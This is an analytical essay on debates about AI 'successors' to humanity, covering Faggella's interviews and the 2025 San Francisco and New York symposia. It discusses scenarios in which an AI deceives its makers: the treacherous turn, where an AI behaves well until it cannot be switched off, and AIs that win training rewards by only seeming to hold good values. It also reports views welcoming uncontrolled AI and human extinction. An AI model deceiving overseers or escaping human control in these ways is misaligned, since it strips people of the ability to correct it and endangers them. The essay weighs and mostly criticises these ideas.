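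Martin Rees welcomes machine successors on the condition that they are conscious. In his book *On the Future* (2018), he called a future of unconscious machines bleak and asked why people should not welcome the dominance of conscious ones. In both futures the machines are far cleverer than people, so he was not saying that consciousness alone is enough. But a clever, conscious tyrant would still meet his condition. In a conversation excerpted by The Marginalian (2017), he hoped that humanity's successors would have "a better understanding of the world", but a tyrant could have that too.

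Rees is in no hurry for AI to replace people. He helped found a center at the University of Cambridge that studies how to keep humanity from destroying itself. He also expects machine minds to do especially well in deep space, because they would not need air and might find it easier to build enormous structures without gravity. If they have little use for Earth, people might lose much less by stepping aside than the title of his interview suggests.

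Richard Sutton welcomes AI successors more warmly and with fewer conditions. Faggella, in *Richard Sutton*, titled the interview "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". But humans together decide what happens to forests, rivers and every other species, and they could lose this power even though no person or committee has ever steered history or planned how to use it.

Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, recounts in full a talk Sutton gave at a Toronto conference in 2023. Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. He thought AIs could have their own goals without causing a disaster, since people with different goals mostly manage to live together. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, but suggested that people might treat some AIs more like citizens than tools, and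 that it would be unethical to keep powerful ones as slaves.

The comparison with slavery is a reason to free AIs only if they have interests of their own. It is an equally good reason not to build such AIs if their makers mean to use them as servants. Citizenship also fits oddly with succession, because a citizen has one vote and must obey the law like everyone else, while a successor takes over. Sutton wanted both, since he also told the conference that people should not resist the rise of AI and should celebrate its achievements as an extension of their own civilization.

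In September 2025 Sutton gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable. First, no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will go beyond the human level to superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AIs or AI-enhanced humans will run the world.

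The middle two steps look more plausible now than when he made the argument. The other steps are weaker. Countries that agree about very little have still banned things together. Every member of the United Nations, for example, has ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be much harder to restrain because it is worth far more money than those chemicals were, but the lack of a world government does not prove that restraint is impossible. Rifat reports that the speakers in Toronto agreed that culture and individual decisions can change the course of technology, which is hard to reconcile with inevitability.

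Intelligence also leads to power less reliably than Sutton's argument requires. Humans dominate chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, but the most intelligent humans do not dominate everyone else. Power depends on wealth, numbers and law too, and a superintelligent AI might quickly acquire the first two by copying itself and selling the copies' labor. Sutton may therefore be right about AIs in general, but he would need to say more about how their intelligence would give them power.

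Even if every step of Sutton's argument is correct, his conclusion covers two very different futures, one with AI successors and one with enhanced humans. The enhanced humans could be the grandchildren of people now alive, and many who dread an AI takeover would welcome them. Sutton also told Patel that the outcomes could be good or bad. His argument that some successor is coming therefore leaves open Faggella's question of which one to hope for.

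Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, a company Sutton founded with a former student to build agents that, unlike today's chatbots, learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people. They are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Children also learn from experience, but they start with human bodies and feelings. An agent that had neither, and had not learned from human writing, would have much less in common with people than a chatbot does, and Sutton's comparison of AIs to children would be harder to accept.

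### Shapira's reply to Sutton

Faggella's interview with Sutton drew an 86-minute response from Liron Shapira, a podcaster who expects AI to wipe out humanity. In *Richard Sutton Dismisses AI Extinction Fears with Simplistic Arguments*, Shapira (2024) went through Sutton's hopes for peaceful AI, cooperation and decentralization. He also raised the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's name for a scenario in which an AI behaves well only until people can no longer switch it off.

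The treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is powerful, is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge a successor by how it cooperates. An AI has reasons to be honest as long as people can help or hurt it, but once they no longer can, its honesty depends entirely on its character. Years of good behavior by a weak AI are therefore poor evidence of how it would treat powerless people, since an AI with bad aims would have behaved the same way.

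Sutton might reply that no single AI would ever be in control. In a decentralized world, thousands of AIs would watch one another, and none could get away with a betrayal. But the AIs could keep peace among themselves without including people in it, just as European powers in the nineteenth century often avoided fighting one another while they divided up Africa.

In June 2026 Shapira summed up his general case in three claims: godlike AI is coming soon, people will not align the first such systems, and the outcome would be lethal even if they did. The third would most weaken Sutton's argument, which relies on many free agents reaching a balance that people can live with. It is also the hardest to prove, because it has to hold for every way a world of aligned AIs might settle.

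Shapira has also debated a successionist who uses the name Lumpenspace. They disagreed mainly about the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Lumpenspace denied that intelligence tends toward morality, but thought that a superintelligence would not turn the universe into paperclips because "it's boring". But boredom probably evolved in animals because those that kept exploring found more food, and a machine built without it could make paperclips forever. Someone could agree with Shapira about all of this and still think that a peaceful successor would be good if anyone knew how to build one.

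### Keeping room for people

The title of the first interview in the series, "AGI That Saves Room for Us", fits a proposal Bostrom had made ten years earlier in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He discussed the view that the best possible universe would be full of "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Someone who held this view might want to convert everything, including people, into hedonium. Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for humans and giving the rest to hedonium. The hedonist would lose one galaxy out of a hundred billion, and humans would have a home for billions of years.

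He and the economist Carl Shulman later quantified a similar bargain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They compared three futures in which resources go entirely to humans, entirely to digital minds that get far more well-being from them than humans do, or 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the split is 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. For ordinary people, it might be more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because the digital minds would make them so rich. Toby Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, so the human share would be around two million galaxies.

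This is a much better answer to Faggella than insisting that humans should have everything, because it shows that even a person who accepts his claims about higher goods has almost nothing to gain by pushing people out entirely. But the bargain is generous only because space is so large. In the first few decades, the two sides would compete for the land, electricity and metal on one planet, where 0.01% of the land is about 15,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Connecticut.

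Scott Aaronson, who teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, is more concerned with what happens to human values. Faggella's title for his interview describes an AGI that "evolves our values without replacing them". By Aaronson's standard, values may change as long as the later ones grow out of the earlier ones. For example, many of the people who ended slavery in the United States developed an existing value, because they appealed to an equality that the country professed but slaveholders had failed to follow. A conqueror who abolished slavery to impose his own cult would have replaced that value. It will often be hard to tell which has happened, because people can trace almost any new value to an older one.

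The notes to that interview also recommend a TEDx talk by Aaronson about what is special about people once machines can do everything they do. He pointed out that anyone can copy an AI, rewind it and run it again, whereas a person gets only one chance at each decision. He suggested teaching AIs to revere minds that nobody can copy. This would protect people without relying on their intelligence, which machines could soon surpass. But people would lose this protection if somebody learned to copy brains, and it is not obvious that they would then matter less.

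### Something to carry on

Jeff Hawkins, founder of the brain research company Numenta, wants knowledge to survive. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he contrasted knowledge with genes, which spread whether or not that benefits anyone, and recommended "estate planning" for humanity. One of his ideas was to put satellites carrying an archive of human knowledge in orbit around the sun, so that someone could find the archive millions of years after humans went extinct.

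An archive on a satellite, however, has no mind and cannot rule. Hawkins also wants intelligent machines that can travel and make discoveries, but he thinks they will have no desires unless people build them in. A machine without desires could carry knowledge very well, but it would not be a successor in Faggella's sense because it would have no aims with which to decide the future. Knowledge may also need someone who cares about it, since a proof does little good if no conscious being ever reads it.

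Faggella titled his interview with Joscha Bach, the sixth guest, "Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games" (*Joscha Bach*). A game here is any pursuit of a goal over time, and people are often bad at long ones. Fishing fleets took so much cod from the waters off Newfoundland that Canada had to close the fishery in 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work. Everyone involved would have done better over fifty years by catching less. A mind that could plan over a million years and keep to its plan might avoid similar mistakes on a much larger scale.

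But a game can be long without being worth playing. A paperclip maximizer would also plan over millions of years. Long games do encourage cooperation, for the same reason that the two shopkeepers are honest, but only among players who will still need one another later.

Robin Hanson thinks that a successor must be able to adapt, and that humanity is losing its own ability to do so. His main worry is "cultural drift". For most of history there were thousands of separate cultures, and those with harmful habits tended to shrink or disappear. Now much of the world shares one culture, so its habits can get worse with no rival culture for comparison. He often cites falling birth rates. South Korean women averaged 0.72 children each in 2023, while a stable population needs about 2.1. The Amish, who keep apart from modern culture, double their numbers about every twenty years.

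Hanson's standard is unusual because it applies to people as much as to machines, and people currently do poorly by it. It is also hard to dismiss, because a successor that cannot last will lose its other virtues too. But lasting is a very low standard. A cancer that began in a single dog several thousand years ago still survives by spreading between dogs when they mate, and nobody would want it as humanity's successor, however well it has adapted.

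Hanson has called the present a "dream time", a period of abundance before resources become scarce again. Once they do, selection would tend to remove anything that used more resources than it helped to secure, which might include music, leisure and perhaps consciousness. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, the eighteenth guest, offers a way to keep adaptation without accepting everything it produces. He studies selection between groups. Selfish individuals often do better than generous ones in the same group, but generous groups tend to do better than selfish groups. According to CastFox, he and Faggella discussed how humanity could act as a steward of evolution, guiding its changes without trying to stop them. But a steward needs a standard other than adaptiveness to decide which changes to encourage.

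Few of these answers mention kindness, though Michael Levin's comes closer than most. He measures a mind partly by the size of the largest goals it can pursue. A bacterium may respond to sugar right next to it, while a person can worry about the climate a century from now. In a 2022 paper on biology and Buddhism, he and his colleagues proposed that intelligence grows as a being extends the range of what it cares about. Faggella also titled his interview with the independent researcher Weaver Weinbaum "Designing Intelligence for Freedom and Care". A mind that cared about more and more beings would be a far more attractive heir than one that merely lasted, but a mind can work on an enormous scale without caring about anyone in particular, as governments often do.

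### More than one heir

Joe Carlsmith, the fifteenth guest, describes the successor as a civilization that is growing wiser, according to Faggella's summary in *Joe Carlsmith*. He would use AI as tools to help people think more clearly, do better philosophy and stay closer to what is truly good. He gave the interview in a personal capacity and has since joined Anthropic to work on the character of its AI models.

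Carlsmith's answer avoids the hardest part of Faggella's question, since nobody has to decide whether to trust a single new mind with everything. But a tool for thinking, unlike a hammer, can end up making its user's decisions, just as a clerk decides the cases when a judge signs whatever the clerk drafts. If AI did most of a civilization's moral reasoning, the people in charge might slowly lose control in all but name. Carlsmith's proposal works best if people use AI to test their own reasoning and still do much of it themselves.

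Blaise Agüera y Arcas expects people and machines to grow together. According to CastFox's summary, he thinks cooperation and merging drive evolution toward greater complexity and deeper interdependence. He and his colleagues published an experiment on this in 2024. They filled a computer with about 130,000 short strings of random code, then repeatedly picked two, joined them, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and split it again. After many rounds, self-copying programs appeared and took over, although nobody had written one or rewarded copying.

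The experiment is good evidence that something a little like life can arise from simple interactions, but weaker evidence that mergers go well for everyone involved. The standard example of a successful merger is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. Its ancestor was a free-living bacterium that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago. That bacterium probably had thousands of genes, whereas human mitochondria have 37 and cannot live alone. If people merge with AI, they could be the partner that loses its independence.

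At the Toronto conference, Agüera y Arcas told Sutton that fears about AI rely too much on the idea of dominance. As Rifat reports, he said there was virtually no case in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That depends on what counts as exterminating. The naturalist Georg Steller described a species of giant sea cow in the North Pacific in 1741, and by 1768 hunters who only wanted meat had killed the last of them. An AI could do similar harm without any wish to dominate, by using things that people need.

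Richard Ngo, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, resists choosing a single future. In *Richard Ngo*, Faggella titles their interview "A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures". A state space is the set of all conditions a system could be in, so the title suggests that many different futures could be good. Ngo also explores such futures in fiction, which can be a better test than a definition, because a reader who approves of the phrase "a posthuman civilization" may find, after reading twenty pages set in one, that she would hate to live there. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, the third guest, seems to lean the same way, since his interview is about "blooming the space of intelligence and value".

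Other guests describe systems in which it is hard to identify an heir. Faggella, in *Francis Heylighen*, explains the Belgian theorist's idea of "meta-system transitions", in which separate parts organize themselves into something new, as cells did when they formed animals. Bratton treats intelligence as a planetary process that includes humans and machines. Ben Goertzel's second appearance on the podcast, for the twenty-sixth Worthy Successor interview, was about a "primordial soup" of AGI minds. These pictures are probably more realistic than that of a single ruling machine, but they make Faggella's definition harder to apply, because people cannot gladly prefer to be ruled by something they cannot identify.

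### Doubts about the question

Susan Schneider doubts that greater intelligence will bring consciousness. In *Artificial You* (2019), she pointed out that people are most conscious of what they are doing when it is new or difficult. A new driver has to think about every movement of the steering wheel, but an experienced one can cross a city and remember nothing of the drive. She argued that a superintelligence might be an expert at everything, and so might never need to be conscious of anything.

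Experienced drivers are still conscious, and are often thinking about something else, but Schneider's argument is awkward for Faggella, who hopes that capability and rich experience will grow together. Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed testing for consciousness by asking an AI whether it can grasp ideas such as surviving the death of its body, which seem to come easily only to beings with an inner life. The AI must not have learned about consciousness from people, or it could repeat what they say. Today's chatbots were trained on an enormous amount of writing about it, so the test can't be used on them.

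Michael Johnson, who also spoke at one of Faggella's symposia, hopes to "turn consciousness into a real science". The anthropologist and neuroscientist Terrence Deacon is more dismissive of present systems, and his interview is titled "AI Is a 'Deep Fake of Intelligence'". Deacon has long argued that minds arise from the work living things do to maintain themselves, and software does no such work. If he is right, today's AI systems are not early versions of a successor, however impressive they become.

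Stephen Wolfram doubts the whole idea of a ranking. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argued that almost any process that is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other process. His favorite examples are rows of black and white squares that change according to a short rule, yet produce patterns that nobody can predict without running the rule. On this view, the weather already performs computations as sophisticated as those in a brain, so there is no ranking with sea snails at the bottom, people in the middle and a successor at the top.

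Wolfram has illustrated this with a box that contains a trillion uploaded human souls. From the outside, the box is full of electrons moving in complicated ways, and so is a rock. He thinks the box is special because of its connection to human history. This is close to Bernard Williams's view that human beings matter to people because people are human.

Faggella can reasonably reply that two processes can be equally complex without being equally valuable. A person in agony and a person in love may have equally complex brains. Wolfram's principle counts against ranking minds by computing power, but Faggella could rank them by what they feel. He would then need the science of consciousness that Johnson wants, which nobody has yet.

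### Whom Faggella asked

Guests in the Worthy Successor series had already agreed to discuss a worthy successor. Counting only their answers would miss some of the people most likely to say that nobody should build one, who appear in Faggella's other series. An earlier set of five interviews included Dileep George of Google DeepMind, under the title "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor", and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who argued for a pause.

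Of the twelve guests in the table, only Sutton and Rees come close to gladly accepting replacement, and Rees attaches a condition that nobody can yet check. This is mildly surprising if Faggella picks guests who sympathize with him, and less so if he picks them for variety. He has not published a rule for choosing guests, so the table can't be used to estimate how common any of these views is among scientists or philosophers, let alone among everyone else. Schneider is the only woman among the guests on episodes 12 to 30, and nearly all of the guests work in North America or Europe.

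A survey would need a different method from these interviews. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered questions about when machines would outperform humans and how bad the consequences might be. Even a survey like that could show only what researchers believe, and knowing how to train a neural network does not make them authorities on which minds deserve to inherit the future.

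The interviews are more useful as a collection of proposals. Guests who took Faggella's question seriously gave very different answers: a conscious machine, a growing library, and a wiser human civilization. These are different goals, so a society that built exactly the successor Hawkins describes could produce something Rees would call bleak.

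## The San Francisco and New York symposia of 2025

In addition to interviewing guests one at a time about their views, Faggella held symposia in San Francisco in early June 2025 and in New York that September. Kylie Robison reported on the San Francisco meeting for WIRED, and Sigal Samuel attended the New York one for Vox.

### A Sunday afternoon in San Francisco

The first symposium took place on a Sunday afternoon in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. About 100 people came, some from major AI labs, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), which summarized WIRED's report. The writer Ginevra Davis spoke about what values AI should have, and the philosopher Michael Edward Johnson spoke about consciousness. Faggella gave the third and last talk, arguing for axiological cosmism.

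He told WIRED that people at the big labs know that AGI is "likely to end humanity" but avoid the subject, and that he held the event to break this silence. He blamed their incentives, as Tangermann reports in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*. Taken literally, the claim that they avoid the subject is wrong. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But they were discussing extinction as a disaster to prevent. Company leaders rarely discuss whether humanity could give up its place in a *good* way, and incentives probably explain part of their silence, since a chief executive who publicly looked forward to a successor would alarm customers and regulators. Some who keep quiet, though, may just think the idea is bad.

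Tangermann called the vision at the symposium largely fantastical, because language models still failed at basic tasks. He cited a paper that Apple researchers had published about a week earlier, which found that the models' accuracy collapsed once problems became complex enough. AI has since improved so much that this objection is now weak. Today's General Counsel complained instead that the speakers had ignored climate change and threats to democracy.

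### Davis and cosmic alignment

Davis argued that trying to hard-code human values into AI may be futile. Her alternative, *cosmic alignment*, is to design AI that seeks universal values people have not discovered yet.

The best argument for this comes from history. If the Romans had built a powerful machine and fixed its values forever, it would still be defending slavery and staging gladiator fights. People today probably hold some belief that their descendants will find just as shocking, though nobody knows which one, and a machine that locked in the values of 2025 could make that mistake permanent.

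But this is an argument against making values permanent, and people can avoid doing that without asking AI to look for cosmic values. AI companies mostly shape their models with examples, ratings and written principles, and they can revise all of these for the next model. People could keep AI open to correction and go on arguing about what is right. That is roughly how Europeans came to reject slavery, although it took them far too long.

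Cosmic alignment is also hard to turn into a training method. To change how an AI behaves, developers usually give it good answers to imitate, or score its answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods need a person or another AI that can recognize a good answer. If nobody can state a value yet, nobody can write examples of it or score answers by it.

A developer could try to teach the skill of moral reasoning instead. The system would practice on questions that people have more or less settled, and the developer would hope that its skill carried over to new ones. To test this, someone could train a model only on books written before 1500, ask it about slavery, and see whether it reasoned its way to abolition. Success would be impressive, but the model's makers would know which answer they wanted and might keep adjusting the model until it gave it. Even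 then, the test would show only that an AI can reach values that people reached on their own, whereas Davis hopes for values that people might never have found.

Even if the search succeeds, an AI could work out what is good without being moved to act on it, just as people who think eating meat is wrong sometimes eat it anyway. Davis needs a system that wants to do whatever turns out to be right. Developers can reward a system for *seeming* to want this, but a system that wanted something else could earn the same reward.

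### How would a mistake show?

Suppose an AI trained in this way announces that nothing is more important than matter forming spirals, and begins to rearrange a country accordingly. In ordinary alignment work, the inhabitants' objections would be good evidence that something had gone wrong. In cosmic alignment they are much weaker evidence, because people might object just as strongly to a real discovery that was beyond their understanding. The further an AI is supposed to surpass human values, the weaker this evidence becomes.

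A panel of wise people could check each announcement, but if mistakes greatly outnumbered real discoveries, most of the values the panel accepted could still be mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI announces 100 new values, of which five are genuine. A good panel accepts four of the five genuine values and rejects 80 of the 95 mistakes. It has then accepted 19 values, 15 of which are mistakes. A panel with better judgment would do better, but its judgment would still rest on the human understanding that the AI is meant to go beyond.

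This problem is less severe in mathematics because a simple program can check every step of an AI's proof, even one that no human would have thought of, while no such program exists for values.

Developers could train several systems separately and compare their conclusions. If the systems disagreed, at least one would be wrong. Agreement would be less informative, because today's models learn from much the same human writing and might all pick up the same error.

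The safest version would forbid the AI to act against the moral beliefs people are surest of, such as that torture is wrong, and let it suggest anything within those limits. This would protect the Danes, but it would also build some human values into the AI permanently, which is close to what Davis called futile.

### Where universal values might come from

Davis's idea sounds less mysterious next to a related one from Nick Bostrom, the first guest in Faggella's Worthy Successor series. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that there may be norms that rest on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", which might include civilizations far more advanced than ours. He thinks people may have reason to build a superintelligence that is a good cosmic citizen and respects these norms. Insisting that human norms win at all costs might be arrogant, like a person who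 cares only about their own interests.

On this view, an AI that looks for cosmic values is trying to learn what other minds want or have agreed to, and it could be right or wrong about that. But the norms it finds could be bad. A shopkeeper in a town run by gangsters has good reason to learn their rules, but those rules don't make an act right. Bostrom claims that there may be both prudent and moral reasons to conform to the host's norms. The prudent reasons are easy to see if the host is powerful, while the moral ones depend on what the host is like.

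Nobody has observed the host, and *What can we say about the cosmic host* raises the possibility of a deeper obstacle to understanding it. People think about morality and politics in languages that grew out of human life, so they may be unable to step outside the human condition. An AI that learned to think from human writing could have the same problem. This may be too pessimistic, since physicists who grew up speaking ordinary languages worked out quantum mechanics, which is very unlike everyday life. But they could find their mistakes through experiments, which would not be available to someone exploring morality.

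An older proposal also aims at undiscovered values but derives them from people. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Nobody can state these wishes today, but they would be facts about human beings, so an AI could find them by studying people.

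Davis's proposal faces a difficulty when compared with Yudkowsky's. If universal values exist and people would accept them after enough thought, then Yudkowsky's AI would arrive at them too, and there is no need to aim at the cosmos directly. The two proposals would lead to different results only if people would still reject the universal values after perfect reflection. In that case, it is hard to see why anyone should build a machine to pursue them. A firm believer in objective morality could consistently answer that people ought to do what is right even if they could never be persuaded that it is right, but few people would risk their children's future on that view.

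David Dalrymple, who suggested wisdom to Faggella as a standard for successors, has since developed a research program that resembles cosmic alignment but gives the AI a clearer direction. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from July 2026, introduces it as "Bodhitropic Alignment". AIs would cultivate the wisdom to help all beings reach their highest potential and would care about an ever wider circle of beings. Like Davis's proposal, the program relies on moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. Dalrymple now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, lower than he used to.

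Dalrymple's program has an advantage over a search for unknown values, because people already know what care looks like and could see that an AI had failed if it came to care about fewer beings. But he also wants AIs to take over more and more of the design of their next generations, and small losses would then compound. If each generation kept 99% of what was good about the one before, only about 37% would be left after a hundred generations. The AIs would have to correct such losses as well as avoid causing them.

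### Johnson and the risk of not knowing

Johnson warned that people who build AI without understanding consciousness might enslave an AI that can suffer, or might trust one that cannot suffer. This warning applies whether or not universal values exist. He wanted machines to learn to pursue "the good", which he left undefined.

Enslaving something that suffers would clearly be terrible, but it is less clear why an inability to suffer should make an AI untrustworthy. People trust elevators and pocket calculators, which presumably feel nothing, and they have good reason to distrust many conscious beings, including some humans. Johnson's concern makes more sense for a mind with wide powers over others. A person who has been in pain knows from experience why it is bad, while an unfeeling AI would have to take this on trust and might not care. The concern makes even more sense for a successor,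 because if people handed the universe to a machine they believed was happy, and it felt nothing, no one would be left to enjoy what they had given up.

The two mistakes call for different precautions, and a little arithmetic shows how different. Let p be the probability that an AI is conscious. Let F be the harm that people do if they treat it as conscious and it is not, and let D be the harm if they treat it as unconscious and it is conscious after all. Treating it as conscious is then the better bet when

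p > F / (F + D).

Suppose a laboratory could spend an hour changing an experiment so that it would no longer distress an AI, if the AI can feel distress. If the possible suffering is a thousand times as bad as losing the hour, the laboratory should make the change as long as the chance that the AI is conscious is above about 0.1%. But if giving the future to an unconscious machine would be a thousand times as bad as making a conscious one wait, people should refuse a handover unless that chance is above about 99.9%. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that an AI is conscious should therefore treat it kindly but not hand it the future.

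In *Not understanding sentience is a significant x-risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant imagines an AI that knows it is not sentient but sincerely accepts human morality. It notices that its makers could not have known this when they built it and were not trying very hard to find out. It concludes that they are monsters who cannot be trusted to carry out the values they claim to hold. People's carelessness about AI suffering might therefore endanger them even if the AI never suffered. The scenario assumes an AI that judges people harshly, but it also suggests making a serious effort to find out whether AIs are sentient. Another participant worries that wrongly believing an AI is sentient could be much worse than people assume, and the case of the handover supports that worry.

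### What Johnson would have people measure

Johnson is known for the *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, which he worked on at the Qualia Research Institute, according to *Symmetry, Beauty, and the Shape of Consciousness*, The Trajectory's notes to his interview with Faggella. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Johnson supposes that a mathematical object could represent any experience completely, and that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. If he were right and someone learned to measure the symmetry, a scientist could tell whether an AI was suffering without relying on what it said.

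The theory could also serve as a definition of "the good", although Johnson did not offer it as one at the symposium. A machine would then pursue the good by making experiences more symmetrical. This raises the same concern as the plastic forest, because a powerful machine would be trying to increase a single quantity. The definition would also leave out everything people value besides feeling good, such as knowing the truth about their own lives.

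A year before the symposium, Johnson (2024) argued in *A Paradigm for AI Consciousness* that atoms are a sturdier basis for consciousness than bits, because computation depends partly on interpretation and the behavior of atoms does not. The same program can run on very different machines, and one can describe what a given chip is doing in more than one way. He therefore looks for consciousness in a system's physical structure, a view he put more bluntly in the title of an earlier essay, "AIs aren't conscious; computers are". He suggests electromagnetism as a good guide to that structure, and says that brains and computers have significantly different shapes.

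If he is right, moving a successor to a new kind of chip could change or end its feelings without changing anything it said. Faggella's hope that an AI might reassure him in conversation would then be misplaced, and someone would have to inspect the hardware initially and after every upgrade.

Johnson also thinks that the need for computers to work efficiently may broadly protect against "s-risk", the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, though nobody can yet test this claim about future machines.

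Johnson's theory is far from complete, even for human beings. It starts from physics and has to work through chemistry and neuroscience to explain why a massage feels good. Its defenders answer that symmetry appears at many scales and might connect them. Other researchers start from different ideas. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, a skeptical overview of the field, devotes a chapter to ten *possibly* essential features of consciousness. A company that took Johnson's warning seriously would therefore have to act on a guess or wait for scientists to agree, which may take decades. Until they agree, it could at least use the arithmetic above to decide which guess to favor.

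Johnson has written online that research on alignment and research on consciousness are different but related. He hopes to find true results that language models would be bad at discovering but good at using. He also admitted a mistake in trying to get his theory of suffering to AI systems that might one day need it. He had stored important results in PDF files, and then realized that the major collections of training text did not yet include PDFs.

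### Carson's dissent in New York

The second symposium met at the New York Academy of Sciences. The organizers let Samuel attend on the condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. According to Vox, they set this rule because the people there knew their view was taboo. The rule made it easier for employees of AI companies to speak frankly, but it also means that readers cannot ask them what they meant or find out how senior they are.

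Brad Carson is one of the few people Vox names. He served in Congress and as Under Secretary of the Army, and now leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for rules on AI. When Carson called for AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him he was brave to have come to "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

Carson made the modest claim that "there is an option out there", which could be true even if AI can be conscious and minds better than human ones are possible. But many arguments for succession depend on people having no choice. If AI can remain a tool, the employee who told Teslo that he saw no alternative to yielding control was overlooking one.

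Showing that the option would last is harder. A country whose generals took advice from an AI but made their own decisions might lose a war to one whose AI gave the orders. Each country might then hand over a little more control, although all would rather have kept it. Carson seems aware of this kind of problem, since The Trajectory also carries an interview with him about how the United States and China could compete over AGI with "civility and understanding". An agreement between the two countries would make his option much more stable, if each could check that the other was complying.

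Faggella deserves some credit for inviting the former congressman and letting him tell the audience that its main idea was unnecessary.

### On the hotel balcony

Faggella's talk received loud applause. Afterward he and a couple of dozen guests went for drinks on the balcony of a nearby hotel, where Samuel found that they did not all agree. Some did not call themselves successionists. The group included transhumanists as well as posthumanists, who hope for descendants that leave humanity behind.

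A biologist sitting across from Samuel was excited about merging people with AI. He wanted to ask AI how best to do it and then "take it off the leash", so that it would control its own evolution and, through the merger, human evolution. He said only a select group of people would make it to the next stage.

The biologist's plan would take control away from humans, although people often propose merging as a way to keep it. Once free of human control, the AI would decide what the merged beings became, and the human part of them would have little or no say. In the terms of this debate, he was a control successionist who expected some people to survive. He did not explain who would select them. The people on the balcony would probably choose themselves if the decision were theirs, while the AI might choose people whose traits suited its own plans.

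The man beside Samuel, a researcher at a major AI company, said cheerfully that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" no humans surviving. He argued that because AI systems learn from human text, the human spirit would in some sense live on.

This argument has some merit, since a reader can still get to know the Sumerians through their hymns, proverbs and complaints about schoolteachers, even though nobody has spoken Sumerian as a mother tongue for about 4,000 years. But nobody would tell a Sumerian mother that her family's death did not matter because their writing would survive. Text also preserves people very unevenly. A man who posted online every day for twenty years would contribute far more to the machine's "spirit" than a grandmother in Niger who never learned to write, though she may have been wiser.

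His argument is also quite different from Faggella's. He never mentions whether the AI would feel anything, so an unconscious machine that had read every book would satisfy him, while Faggella would call it a failure. Both men can say they are at ease with the end of humanity "on the cosmic level," but Faggella cares about experience, whereas the researcher, at least in that conversation over drinks, cared about a legacy.

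Vox describes the people at the symposium as part of a subculture of "AI successionists". The label fits the researcher better than the biologist. Torres objects that it leaves out people who want to become posthuman themselves but reject AI successors. It would also be too broad if applied to everyone in the room, since some were mainly hoping to live forever.

### Who attended, and what that proves

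The press reports contain three kinds of evidence about who came to the two meetings, and they are not equally good.

| Evidence | San Francisco | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Named speakers | Davis, Johnson, Faggella | Faggella, Carson |
| Affiliations that journalists reported | Major AI labs | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, and think tanks that shape US policy on AI |
| The organizer's own claims | Founders of AI companies worth $100 million to $5 billion, and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI" | Most of the room disagreed with Carson |

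The speakers tell us the most because they stated their views publicly. Of the four, Carson openly opposed the idea. Johnson's talk supports the case for delaying a successor as much as the case for building one. He cites Faggella's essay in his paper on AI consciousness, but scholars often cite work they disagree with.

Faggella made his claims about the San Francisco guests in a LinkedIn post about his own event, so they deserve less weight. He did not name the founders, and the range he gave would be accurate even if only two had attended, one at each end. He also did not explain how he decided which philosophers were important. His remark about the New York audience may well have been right, since he had invited them, but nobody took a vote. The applause for his talk is not a good substitute for one, because people may clap when they find a speaker interesting or when everyone else is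 clapping.

The attendees' affiliations are the most newsworthy part of the evidence and the easiest to misread, because people also go to such events out of curiosity, to meet investors, to look for a job or to argue. Samuel attended and then wrote an article against the idea, but she would look like a supporter to someone who had only the guest list.

Attendance is even weaker evidence of what a company intends. If five people from a laboratory with 2,000 employees came to New York, they would be 0.25% of its staff, and they might not have told their managers. A laboratory that strongly opposed succession could easily have five curious employees, so their presence hardly changes the odds that the company favors it. A budget for building a successor, or an instruction to train a model to take control, would be much better evidence, but neither Vox nor Tangermann reports anything of the kind.

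Samuel did, however, hear the researcher on the balcony say what he believed, so at least one person at a major AI company is content for humanity to die out. Readers do not know which company employs him, whether he has any influence over its models, or whether he would have said the same sober and on the record.

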